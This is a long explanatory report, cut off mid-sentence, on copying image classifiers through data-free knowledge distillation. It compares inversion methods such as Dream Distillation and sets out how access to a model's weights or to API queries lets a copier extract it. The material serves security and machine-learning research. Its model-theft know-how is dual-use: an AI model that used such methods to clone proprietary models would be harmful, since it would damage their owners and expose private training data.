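# Copying a neural network without its training data: synthetic images inverted from the teacher, and what they show about model theft

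## What it means to copy a network without its data

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to a category, such as "cat" or "truck". Companies train classifiers on large collections of labelled images, and many keep the images private because they show patients or customers or were expensive to collect. They share the trained network more freely, and may give it to a partner, install it on phones or sell its answers over the internet. The question is whether keeping the training images secret also stops other people from copying the network.

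The usual way to make such a copy is knowledge distillation, in which a new network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained network, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) named and developed the method. Both networks need input images during this process, usually the training images or similar ones. Data-free distillation uses synthetic images instead. One way to make them is inversion, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent until the teacher's activations or outputs match a chosen target. *Dream Distillation* (Bhardwaj, Suda and Marculescu, 2019) did this with targets from a single layer. In this literature, "no data" covers several situations that differ a good deal in how much the copier knows.

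Researchers mostly test these methods on public image collections and withhold the training pictures from the student, so the secrecy is simulated. Four collections recur:

- MNIST holds small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training.
- CIFAR-10, as Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes it, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing.
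- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in 100 classes, which leaves only 500 training images per class.
- ImageNet, the basis of the contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, document, has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes by the count in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016).

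Networks usually receive ImageNet images at 224 by 224 pixels, which is 49 times as many numbers per image as in CIFAR-10. A method that works on the small images may well fail on the large ones.

### From pixels to probabilities

The teacher in *Dream Distillation* is WRN-40-4, a network with 40 convolutional layers and about 8.9 million parameters. The design comes from *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016).

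A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, with a red, green and blue value for each of 1,024 pixels. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel or feature map, that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. As the image passes through WRN-40-4, it becomes 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid, then 128 on a 16 by 16 grid, and finally 256 on an 8 by 8 grid.

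Average pooling then replaces each of the 256 final grids with the mean of its 64 values. If $a_c(i,j)$ is the value of channel $c$ at position $(i,j)$, the pooled value is

$$h_c = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} a_c(i,j).$$

The 256 values together are the pooled activations. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this kind of averaging to replace the large, easily overfitted layers that used to sit at the end of a classifier. Averaging discards position, so roughly, the vector $h$ can indicate that a picture contains something like a wheel, but not where the wheel is.

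The last layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class. This gives the logits, one raw score per class, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities that add up to one. The output depends only on $h$, so the teacher gives the same answer for any two pictures with the same pooled activations, however different they look to a person. A copier can therefore get the same output from a strange synthetic image as from a photograph, if their pooled activations match. But the student has to learn from the pixels, and what it learns from strange ones may not carry over to real photographs.

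Most modern image networks also contain batch-normalisation layers, which store a summary of the training data. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) describes how such a layer works during training. It computes each channel's mean and variance over all images and positions in a small batch, subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. A deployed network should give the same answer for an image whatever else is in the batch, so the layer then uses a fixed mean and variance. In the common implementation reviewed in *Revisit Batch Normalization* (2018), these are running averages. After each batch, the stored mean $\mu$ becomes $(1-\alpha)\mu + \alpha m$, where $m$ is the batch's mean and $\alpha$ is a small constant, and the stored variance follows the same rule. Anyone who receives the model file also receives these statistics.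 They are only two numbers per channel and contain no individual image, but *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) treats them as a history of the training data at many levels of the network and builds its method on them.

### The distillation loss

A hard label is just the name of the top class. A soft label is the full list of class probabilities. Distillation normally uses soft labels, and it softens them further with a temperature $\tau$, which divides the logits $z_k$ before the softmax:

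$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}.$$

At $\tau = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. Higher temperatures spread the probability more evenly. If $p$ is the teacher's softened output for an image $x$ and $q$ is the student's at the same temperature, the student's training minimises

$$L = \tau^2 \sum_x \sum_k p_k(x)\,\ln\frac{p_k(x)}{q_k(x)}.$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two outputs agree and grows as the student gives low probability to classes that the teacher rates highly. The formula does not use true labels, so distillation can run on unlabelled images. Hinton and colleagues used cross-entropy instead, which differs from the KL divergence only by a term that does not depend on the student, so both losses train the student identically. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for smaller gradients at high temperature and matters mainly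 when training also includes a loss on true labels. After training, the student goes back to $\tau = 1$.

Suppose a teacher knows three classes and sees a photograph of a cat that looks a little like a dog:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Soft label, τ = 1 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Soft label, τ = 4 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |

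Suppose one student reproduces these logits exactly and another swaps the last two, giving −1 to dog and 3 to truck. Both answer "cat" with 88% confidence. Training on the hard label cannot distinguish them, because the cross-entropy is 0.13 for each. The KL divergence at $\tau = 4$ is zero for the first student and 0.21 for the second (before the factor $\tau^2$). The soft label therefore corrects the second student for treating the cat as more similar to a truck than to a dog, even though both students already classify the picture correctly.

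The temperature matters because when a teacher is confident, this information is contained in very small probabilities. Hinton and colleagues describe a teacher that is almost certain an image shows a handwritten 2, but gives "3" one chance in a million and "7" only one in a billion. For a 2 in different handwriting, it might rate "7" a thousand times likelier than "3" instead. The ratio describes the shape of the digit, but at $\tau = 1$ it barely affects the loss. At very high temperatures, minimising the loss becomes equivalent to matching the logits by least squares, provided the logits average zero for each image.

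Their experiments on MNIST suggest that a student can learn this way despite large gaps in the images, though not gaps of any size. A large teacher made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller network trained on true labels alone made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also matched the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20. When they removed every 3 from the student's training images, it made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test images of a 3, mostly because the constant it added to the logit for "3" was far too low. Once they raised that constant, the student got 98.6% of the 3s right. However, they chose the correction based on test performance, which a real copier might not be able to do, and the remaining training images were still real handwriting. With only 7s and 8s to learn from, the student got 13.2% of the test set wrong even after a similar correction.

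### Four levels of access

What a copier can do depends mostly on what they hold. Four levels of access cover nearly all the studies.

| Level | What the copier holds | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata plus weights | The trained network, and summaries of its activations on real training images | A licensed partner |
| Weights alone | The trained network, including any batch-norm statistics | Someone who has copied or downloaded a model file |
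| Soft-label queries | Class probabilities for any image they submit | A customer of a service that returns probabilities |
| Hard-label queries | The top class for any image they submit | A customer of a service that returns only a name |

Copying a network from metadata requires the owner's cooperation. Lopes, Fenu and Starner (2017), in *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a company that trains a model in a data centre, records its activations on the training set and releases those records with the model. Another organisation then rebuilds images from the records and uses them to make a smaller network for a smartphone. *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (2019) calls this approach "not completely data-free", which seems right, since somebody had to run real images through the teacher to produce the records. The same objection applies more weakly to batch-norm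 statistics, which also come from real images but are already in the model file, so the owner need not do anything extra to supply them.

Someone with only the weights can run the network privately, as often as they like, and can compute how each pixel affects each activation, which inversion by gradient descent requires. MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques has an entry, *Full AI Model Access*, that describes adversaries who take the model offline, where its owner can hardly detect what they do with it.

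Query access usually comes through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send inputs and receive answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes cloud platforms that typically charge per query and reveal neither the architecture nor the parameters. Query-based attacks therefore begin without access to the model's gradients, and the attacker pays for each image submitted to the API.

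Each level of access includes everything in the rows below it, except the fees. Someone with the weights can compute soft labels for any image, and a soft label contains the hard one. Any kind of copier could therefore use a method that works with hard labels, but success with metadata doesn't show that an API customer could copy the network.

The common names for these levels are not always used in the same way. In this report, "white-box" means having the weights, and "black-box" means only being able to send inputs and read outputs. In the US standards agency's taxonomy, NIST (2025), a "white-box" attacker also knows the training data, and an attacker with the weights but not the data falls into an intermediate "gray-box" class.

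The levels also don't account for any pictures that copiers have of their own. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) consider an attacker who uses part of a public collection of 1.3 million images, without the labels, to copy a model trained on a billion proprietary images. This attacker has none of the training data but has plenty of photographs, and the researchers regard this kind of copying as hard without natural images. Strictly data-free distillation uses no natural images either.

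### Compression, theft and what counts as a copy

Much of the work on data-free distillation aims to shrink a model with its owner's permission. Bhardwaj and colleagues write about firms that must fit a large network onto a small device but are not allowed to see the medical images or speech recordings it was trained on. Model extraction is the same kind of training without permission. In MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, the adversary queries a private model repeatedly and uses its answers as labels to train a separate model, perhaps just to avoid paying per query. The mathematics may be the same in both cases, but the access usually differs because an owner has no reason to prepare metadata for an attacker.

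A copy can also be judged by its accuracy, which is how often the student gives the right answer, or by its fidelity, which is how often it gives the teacher's answer, mistakes included. Suppose a teacher and its student are both 95% accurate on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, so each gets 500 wrong. If the student makes exactly the same mistakes as the teacher, its fidelity is 100%. If it gets 500 other images wrong, the two networks disagree on 1,000 images and its fidelity is 90%.

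Whether accuracy or fidelity matters more depends on the thief's goal. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft for economic gain, where accuracy is enough, from reconnaissance, where the attacker studies the copy in order to attack the original. Reconnaissance requires fidelity because an altered image that the copy misclassifies is then more likely to be misclassified by the original. Fidelity also depends on the test images, since a student can match its teacher on every synthetic image and still disagree with it on photographs. Jagielski and colleagues call perfect fidelity on every possible input "functional equivalence". Even functional equivalence would not reveal the original weights, because in the common ReLU type of network, doubling the weights and bias going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

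Copying a model differs from reconstructing its training data, although the term "inversion" is used for both. MITRE's *Invert AI Model* covers attackers who use a model's confidence scores to recover private information from the training set. Inversion for distillation only has to produce images that are useful for teaching, and these need not resemble any picture in the original collection. NIST likewise classes model extraction as an attack on the privacy of the model, and data reconstruction and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training set) as attacks on the privacy of the data. A copy can still help an attacker learn about the training data. Jagielski and colleagues report that membership inference works better when the attacker has a copy that closely reproduces the victim's confidence in its answers.

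## Images inverted from pooled activations: the 2019 experiment

*Dream Distillation* builds on a scheme that Lopes, Fenu and Starner published two years earlier, in which the owner releases activation records along with the model. Both methods assume the broadest of the four levels of access and differ mainly in which activations the owner records.

### Activation records

Lopes and colleagues make each synthetic image by inversion, with a target that they draw from the record. They compared several kinds of record:

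- Top-layer statistics are the mean and covariance of the teacher's logits on the training images, at a temperature of 8. To get a target, they sample a set of logits with this mean and covariance and set the negative ones to zero.
- All-layer statistics are the same kind of summary for every layer. The loss adds up the squared differences over all the layers, and divides each layer's share by its number of units so that a wide layer does not dominate.
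- Spectral records keep a compressed version of the activations themselves. Lopes and colleagues treat the network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as connections. They rewrite the activations as a sum of patterns on that graph, much as audio compression rewrites a sound as a sum of frequencies, and keep only the largest coefficients. A record can cover the whole network at once or one pair of neighbouring layers at a time, which takes less computation but more storage.

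The MNIST experiments used two teachers. One was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, which scored 96.95% on the test set. The other was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, which scored 98.91%. Each student had about half as many parameters as its teacher.

| What the student learned from | Fully connected student | LeNet-5 student |
|---|---|---|
| Real MNIST images | 95.74% | 98.91% |
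| Top-layer statistics | 68.75% | 77.30% |
| All-layer statistics | 76.38% | 85.61% |
| Spectral record, whole network | 89.41% | 90.28% |
| Spectral record, pairs of layers | 91.24% | 92.47% |

Lopes and colleagues say the results in the second row are poor because one layer leaves the images "underconstrained". Many different inputs produce the same logits, so an image can match its target and still be a bad example of a digit. Accuracy rose as the records became more detailed, which fits this explanation. But even with the best record, the LeNet-5 student made about seven times as many errors as the same student trained on real images.

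The researchers also tried switching off the same random units throughout each batch of synthetic images. This made the images look more like digits, but the accuracy of the fully connected student fell from 76.38% to 76.23%. The drop is tiny, and the result gives no evidence that images that look better to a person train a more accurate student.

A second test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and a larger network trained to classify one yes-or-no attribute. Lopes and colleagues chose the most evenly split attribute, so guessing would score about 50%. The teacher scored 80.82%. A student trained on top-layer statistics scored 54.12%, hardly better than guessing, while students trained on the two spectral records scored 77.56% and 76.94%. All-layer statistics were impractical for this network because covariance matrices grow too quickly with layer size.

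The CelebA baselines are odd, however. The same student scored 81.59% when trained on the true labels, but only 69.53% when distilled from the teacher on the real photographs. Synthetic images should not beat real ones by eight points, so the distillation run on real photographs was probably badly tuned. The 81.59% is the better baseline for the spectral results.

### Clusters of pooled activations

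Bhardwaj and colleagues record only one layer of their teacher, WRN-40-4, and choose its 256 pooled activations instead of the logits. This layer may be enough because it is the final classifier's only input.

The owner first passes 10% of the real CIFAR-10 training images (5,000 pictures) through the teacher and saves the pooled vector of each. K-means clustering then sorts the vectors into groups. The algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The owner keeps the final centres, called centroids. In a companion article in *EdgeAI*, Bhardwaj, Suda and Marculescu (2019) show ten clusters within the airplane class alone. Several clusters per class can preserve differences that a single average would blur, perhaps between airplanes in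 the sky and airplanes on a runway.

The owner also uses principal component analysis to record how the vectors vary within each cluster. The first principal component is the direction in which the vectors spread out most, and each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Each component has a variance, which measures the spread along it. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep about 50 of the 256 possible components for each cluster.

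The metadata, which consists of the centroids and components, takes 0.58 MB. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe this as about 100 times smaller than the 5,000 images, which they put at 58 MB. That figure implies four bytes per pixel value. Ordinary uncompressed images need only one, so the images would take about 15 MB, or about 25 times as much as the metadata.

The published numbers are also not quite consistent. If each of the ten classes had ten clusters, and each cluster had its own 50 components, the metadata would contain 5,100 vectors, slightly more than the 5,000 it summarises, and would take up about 5 MB. The published size of 0.58 MB matches 100 centroids in total plus 50 components per class, so perhaps the clusters in each class shared their components.

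### From a target to an image

The recipient uses the metadata to invent pooled vectors that resemble those of real images. Each target $t_i$ starts from the centroid $c_k$ of some cluster $k$ and adds a random amount of each principal component $p_j^k$ of that cluster:

$$t_i = c_k + \sum_{j} \varepsilon_j\, p_j^k .$$

Each $\varepsilon_j$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and the variance recorded for component $j$. The targets therefore spread out most where the real vectors did. The recipient then looks for an image $X_i$ whose pooled activations $g(X_i)$ lie as close as possible to the target:

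$$\min_{X_i}\ \lVert g(X_i)-t_i\rVert_2^2 .$$

A small example shows both steps. Suppose a teacher has only two pooled values, and one of its clusters has the centroid $(2, 1)$. Its principal components are $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, with variances of 0.25 and 0.01, so typical deviations are 0.5 along the first and 0.1 along the second. If the random draw gives $\varepsilon_1 = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon_2 = -0.1$, the target is

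$$t = (2, 1) + 0.5\,(0.8, 0.6) - 0.1\,(-0.6, 0.8) = (2.46,\ 1.22).$$

Now suppose that an image has only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that the teacher's pooled values are $3x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$. A random starting image of $(0.2, 0.4)$ gives pooled values of $(1.0, 0.6)$. These miss the target by $(-1.46, -0.62)$, so the loss is $1.46^2 + 0.62^2 = 2.52$. The derivatives of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1} = 2\,(3\times(-1.46) - 0.62) = -10.0, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_2} = 2\,(-1.46 - 0.62) = -4.16 .$$

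Both derivatives are negative, so raising either pixel value lowers the loss. Bhardwaj and colleagues use Adam, a form of gradient descent that scales each step by the recent size of the gradient. Its first step moves every pixel by almost exactly the learning rate, which they set to 0.05. The image becomes $(0.25, 0.45)$, its pooled values become $(1.20, 0.70)$, and the loss falls to 1.86. Further steps would lead to $(0.62, 0.60)$, where the match is exact.

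The real search works the same way, but with 3,072 pixel values, 256 pooled values, and the teacher's layers in place of the two simple sums. Bhardwaj and colleagues run 500 steps per image and make 50,000 images, as many as the CIFAR-10 training set contains. That comes to 25 million image updates, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass through the teacher.

They call the results "dreams", after the visualisation program DeepDream. Some of the images for horses, deer and dogs contain distorted animal faces, and the trucks have recognisable wheels. The cat images mostly show a striped pattern, and ships, airplanes and birds are hard to make out.

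*EdgeAI* includes a two-dimensional map in which the sampled targets and the activations of real images cover similar regions. This supports the sampling step, since the targets look statistically like real activations. The map does not test the inversion, because it leaves out the activations that the finished images produced.

### The students' accuracy

The last step is ordinary distillation, with the dreams as the input images. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained two students. One was WRN-16-1, a very small network with about 100,000 parameters, compared with the teacher's 8.9 million. The other had the same architecture as the teacher. They tested both on real CIFAR-10 photographs, on which the teacher was about 95% accurate.

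| Student | Training images | Did the teacher supply outputs? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-16-1 | Real CIFAR-10 images | Yes | about 91% |
| WRN-16-1 | CIFAR-100 images | Yes | about 81% |
| WRN-16-1 | Dreams | Yes | about 79% |
| WRN-40-4 | Dreams | Yes | 88.5% |
| WRN-40-4 | Dreams | No | 44% |

The figures of 79% and 81% come from *EdgeAI*, but the original paper gives both as around 80%. The 91% comes from attention transfer, a form of distillation in which the student is also trained to match maps derived from the teacher's intermediate layers.

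The headline accuracy of 88.5% belongs to the student that is as large as its teacher. This student is a respectable copy, but it makes about 1,150 errors on the 10,000 test images, against the teacher's 500. Its result has no bearing on compression, the stated purpose, because the student is no smaller. Someone who wants to take a model rather than shrink it would naturally choose a same-size student, so for them the 88.5% is more relevant than the 79%. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the fidelity of the copies is unknown.

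The comparison with CIFAR-100 is less favorable to the method. The CIFAR-100 photographs show other kinds of objects and anyone can download them, yet the small student learned about as well from them as from the dreams. Someone copying the network who has its weights and an ordinary collection of similar pictures would therefore gain little from the metadata. Bhardwaj and colleagues answer that alternative images may be expensive or impossible to collect, which is plausible for medical scans. But they tested only CIFAR-10, where alternatives are plentiful, and left medical and speech data to future work.

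In *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* (2019), alternative images worked much better when they were closer to the original task. A teacher with 95.58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 taught one student using CIFAR-100 images and another using the handwritten digits of MNIST. The first reached 90.65% on CIFAR-10 and the second only 28.29%. Both students had the teacher's outputs for every image they saw, but its outputs for digits carry little information about how to classify animals and vehicles.

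Bhardwaj and colleagues give one figure for each setting and report no repeated runs, so the two-point gap between dreams and CIFAR-100 could be chance. They attribute the method's success to clustering, which they say makes the images more diverse, but they did not run a version with one centroid per class. They also computed the metadata from only one share of the real images, 10%, though they planned to try 20%. The experiment shows that the whole procedure worked once on one easy dataset, but not which part made it work.

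### The same images without the teacher

The last row of the table is the best evidence of what the synthetic images contain. When Bhardwaj and colleagues trained WRN-40-4 on the dreams without the teacher, its accuracy was 44%, half of what it reached with the teacher. In that run each image presumably had only a hard label, the class of the cluster its target came from.

Guessing among ten classes would score 10%, so the dreams contain some information about the classes that a new network can learn and apply to photographs. But the other 44.5 points appeared only when the teacher supplied its outputs. The dreams seem to be more useful as inputs for querying the teacher than as examples of cats and trucks.

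The clusters and random noise only approximate real activations, but they are unlikely to be the cause of the low figure. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that used real activations instead. The researchers were studying "non-robust features", which are patterns that help to predict an image's class but that a change too small for people to notice can reverse. They recorded a network's activations on CIFAR-10 training images, at the layer just before the classifier. For each image, they adjusted random noise for 10,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations, then gave the result the original image's true label. A new network trained on these pictures and labels, without the teacher, scored 45.60%.

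That is almost the same as the 44%, even though every target was the exact activation vector of a real image. The architectures and the number of steps differed, so the agreement may be partly coincidence. Still, the run without the teacher would probably have failed even with more accurate metadata.

Two variations in the same study made a large difference:

| Network that supplied the activations | Starting point of each image | Accuracy of a new network trained without the teacher |
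|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random noise | 45.60% |
| Ordinary | Another training photograph, chosen at random | 87.68% |
| Adversarially trained | Random noise | 84.10% |
| Adversarially trained | Another training photograph, chosen at random | 85.40% |

An adversarially trained network is trained on images altered to mislead it, and it relies less on non-robust features. The starting photographs were chosen without regard to the label, so they could not reveal the right class, but they made the final images look like photographs. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that images built from noise on an ordinary network fail because they differ too much from the test photographs. If so, inverted images can teach a student without the teacher's help only if the copier already has real pictures or the teacher was adversarially trained, which is unusual.

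Research on dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one, supports the same conclusion. One distillation method, SRe2L, also makes images by inverting a trained network. In *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) compared SRe2L images with randomly chosen photographs on ImageNet, using 100 images per class. They trained the same type of network, ResNet-18, with three kinds of label.

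| Training images | Hard labels | One soft label per image | A new soft label for each altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRe2L images | 14.89% | 37.33% | 61.38% |
| Random real images | 40.89% | 55.65% | 62.87% |

The student trains on the altered copies in the last column, which are images changed in some way, for example by pasting in a patch from another picture. The teacher labels each copy separately. Photographs beat the synthetic images by 26 points with hard labels, but by only 1.5 points with the most teacher supervision. As in the 2019 experiment, synthetic images do worse mainly when the student trains without the teacher.

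Other work on dataset distillation supports this. In *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found that random training images with soft labels roughly match the best synthetic sets on ImageNet, and concluded that soft labels explain most of the field's success. *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025) reports that images made by optimisation correlate only weakly with hard labels.

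The choice of images still matters. Dey and colleagues say their finding applies to images that resemble real ones and would not extend to pure noise, and the student trained on MNIST digits also suggests a limit. The images have to produce informative outputs from the teacher, but when they do, those outputs seem to matter more than how the images look. This is a problem for an owner who relies on keeping labelled photographs secret, because anyone with the weights can get unlimited outputs from the teacher.

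### Logits and pooled activations compared

Bhardwaj and colleagues present their result as an improvement on Lopes and colleagues, whose single-layer records gave only 68% to 77% accuracy on MNIST, an easier task than CIFAR-10. They conclude that metadata from a single layer is enough. But they recorded 256 pooled activations, while Lopes and colleagues recorded a different layer, the ten logits.

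*Dream Distillation* also used more metadata than the single-layer method, contrary to what the comparison implies. The mean and covariance of ten logits contain 65 distinct numbers, or 650 if the owner keeps a separate record for each class. *Dream Distillation* used 0.58 MB, which holds about 150,000 numbers at four bytes each. As Bhardwaj and colleagues say, this is less than the all-layer records need, which is about 1.4 million numbers for the fully connected MNIST teacher. But the 68% to 77% they cite for single-layer metadata came from a record hundreds of times smaller than their own.

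The networks and image collections also differed. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that the top-layer record would do even worse on CIFAR-10, since it already did badly on MNIST. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it. A fair comparison would invert the same teacher twice, once from its logits and once from its pooled activations, and keep everything else the same.

Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks*, give a reason to doubt that the choice of layer explains the whole difference. They invert images from the teacher's output alone, without metadata. Their targets are plausible sets of class probabilities, chosen using the similarity between the teacher's last-layer weights for each class. On MNIST, with the same LeNet-5 architectures as Lopes and colleagues, their student reached 98.77% accuracy after learning from 24,000 synthetic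 images, compared with 77.30% from the top-layer record and 92.47% from the best spectral record.

Ten output values per image can be enough to copy a digit classifier almost perfectly. Lopes and colleagues were right that many images match the same logits, but this cannot be the main reason their student did so badly. The choice of targets may have mattered more. They set negative logits to zero, for instance, which erased the differences among the classes the teacher scored low, and soft labels are useful partly because of those differences. Altering the synthetic images during training, for example by rotating and shifting them, also helped Nayak and colleagues.

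On CIFAR-10 the same method was less successful. The teacher was 83.03% accurate, a student distilled on real images reached 80.08%, and a student that saw only synthetic images reached 69.56%. Using synthetic instead of real images therefore lost about 10.5 points, compared with about 12 for the small student in *Dream Distillation*. The networks are too different to rank the two methods, but there is no clear advantage in these results for pooled activations over outputs.

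Wang (2021), in *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Soft Targeted Transfer Set Synthesis*, argues that earlier layers make better starting points because their features are less specific to particular classes. Wang samples feature vectors from a normal distribution and uses them as inputs to the teacher's last layer. The correlations in that distribution come from the teacher's weights, not from recorded activations. The last layer turns each vector into a soft label. The teacher's output for the synthetic image must match that label, but the image doesn't have to reproduce the feature vector.

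### Copying without the metadata

*Dream Distillation* is "data-independent" only for the recipient, since its centroids and principal components, like the earlier activation records, come from real images. A thief who copied the weights from a phone or a server would not normally find this metadata, and Wang calls its release "an unusual scenario" in most applications. Owners worried about their training data would have another reason to hesitate before releasing it, although Bhardwaj, Chen and Marculescu (2020), in *New Directions in Distributed Deep Learning*, maintain that the centroids contain no identifying information because they are averages.

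The 88.5% is therefore evidence about licensed compression, and only indirectly about theft. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test a recipient who has to guess the targets, so their experiment cannot show how much accuracy the metadata contributed. Other researchers' work suggests that a copier who has the weights does not need the metadata. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results of three methods alongside *Dream Distillation*. The last two methods use larger networks than Nayak and colleagues did, so the rows are not a ranking.

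| Method | Metadata from real images | Teacher | Student on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dream Distillation*, same-size student | Yes | about 95% | 88.5% |
| Nayak and colleagues | No | 83.03% | 69.56% |
| *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* | No | 95.58% | 92.22% |
| Wang | No | not directly comparable | 93.31% |

*Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* trains a generator to produce images that the teacher classifies with confidence. The student trained on these images came within 3.4 points of the teacher's accuracy and beat the 90.65% that the same student reached when trained on CIFAR-100 photographs. This is a stronger result for synthetic images than the rough tie in *Dream Distillation*, and the copier needs only the model from the owner.

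Wang reached 93.31% after searching for the best spread of the sampled feature vectors and the best value of a setting that rewards strong activations. If that search used accuracy on real test images, as is common, then real photographs influenced the result even though no student trained on them. A copier with no photographs could not choose these settings this way and might do worse.

An owner who withholds activation records therefore makes copying less convenient, but not impossible, for someone who has the weights. Nayak and colleagues and Wang showed that a copier can derive plausible targets from the weights alone, and Yin and colleagues took their targets from the batch-norm statistics that many model files already contain.

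## Mathematical arguments: what synthetic inputs can pin down

A teacher's output depends only on its pooled activations, so many different images can produce the same output. How many such images exist, and whether a student trained on them will also work on photographs, are partly mathematical questions.

### Many images for every target

Let $g(x)$ be the 256 pooled activations that the 2019 teacher, WRN-40-4, computes from an image $x$. Its logits are

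$$z(x) = W g(x) + b,$$

where $W$ contains 256 weights for each of the ten classes and $b$ contains one constant per class. If $g(x)$ equals the target $t$, the logits are exactly $Wt+b$. Near misses do little harm. If $g(x)$ is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target, the logits are within $\lVert W\rVert\,\varepsilon$ of the intended ones, where $\lVert W\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The loss that Bhardwaj and colleagues minimise is $\varepsilon^2$.

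The copier runs the teacher on each finished image, so the student trains on the teacher's actual output for that image rather than on the target. The target matters because it makes this output resemble one the teacher would give for a photograph.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the target fixes only 256 numbers. WRN-40-4 consists of filters, fixed rescalings, averages and ReLUs (functions that replace negative values with zero). Close to almost any image, its pooled activations are therefore a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. A linear function from 3,072 numbers to 256 leaves at least 2,816 independent directions in which the pixels can change, at least slightly, without changing any of the results. The same count works for other targets:

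| What the copier fixes | Numbers fixed | Minimum number of free directions |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 9 | 3,063 |
| Pooled activations | 256 | 2,816 |
| The whole last feature map | 16,384 | 0 |

The ten probabilities add up to one, so only nine are independent. That leaves 247 of the 256 pooled directions with no effect on the probabilities, so an image that matches only the probabilities can still have a very unusual pooled vector.

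If one image hits a given target, many others do too, but this count does not guarantee that any image does. Pixel values have limits, and if a ReLU comes just before the pooling, as it usually does, no pooled activation can be negative, although a randomly sampled target might be negative.

### The right answers for the wrong reasons

Images that share a target may produce quite different activations in the student, which has its own filters. Suppose every synthetic ship is surrounded by blue and every synthetic truck by grey. A student that uses only the surrounding colour can reproduce the teacher's labels for all of these images but fail on a photograph of a truck beside the sea.

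He, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Statistical Priors*, prove that a student trained on the teacher's outputs can reproduce them perfectly on synthetic images and still score no better than chance on real ones. In their example, the synthetic images match the statistics of the real data in the teacher's deep layers, but their backgrounds always agree with the class. If the student must also match the teacher's maps of where in the image the evidence for each class lies, it classifies every real image correctly. They built this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

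Pooling is one source of the problem. It discards position, so a loss computed from the teacher's output cannot control where in the image the evidence appears.

Optimizing synthetic images only for confident classification creates another difficulty. For logits of limited size, He and colleagues show that the classification loss has a single best set of logits for each class, in which all the wrong classes score equally. Minimizing the loss far enough would therefore produce images of cats that the teacher scores as equally similar to trucks and dogs, removing the information that makes soft labels useful.

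Real classes also contain several kinds of image. If a class has $K$ equally common kinds, and the average logits of any two kinds are at least $\Delta$ apart, then the mean squared distance from any single point to the real images' logits is at least

$$\frac{K-1}{2K}\,\Delta^2 .$$

For two kinds this is $\Delta^2/4$, which corresponds to a point halfway between them. The same inequality holds for pooled activations and gives some support to the 2019 decision to store several clusters per class. But it concerns the teacher's activations and does not give the amount of accuracy a student loses when its images are all alike.

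### Why the deepest layer matters most

Matching the statistics of a layer restricts the images further, and He and colleagues prove that the depth of the layer makes a large difference. In their analysis, the synthetic images as a group must have the same mean and variance as the real images in each channel of one layer, and the teacher must also assign each image to its intended class. For the deepest layer, the one that feeds the classifier, they assume the following:

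- All classes are equally common.
- The classifier is a linear function of the pooled activations.
- The pooled activations of real images lie close to one point per class, called the prototype, which points in the same direction as the classifier's weights for that class (measured relative to the average over classes). This pattern, known as neural collapse, tends to appear late in training.
- Within a real image, the activations differ little from one position to another.

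The theorem then limits how far the synthetic images can stray. Take the mean squared distance between a synthetic image's pooled activations and the real prototype of its class, and add the mean squared variation across positions. The sum is at most

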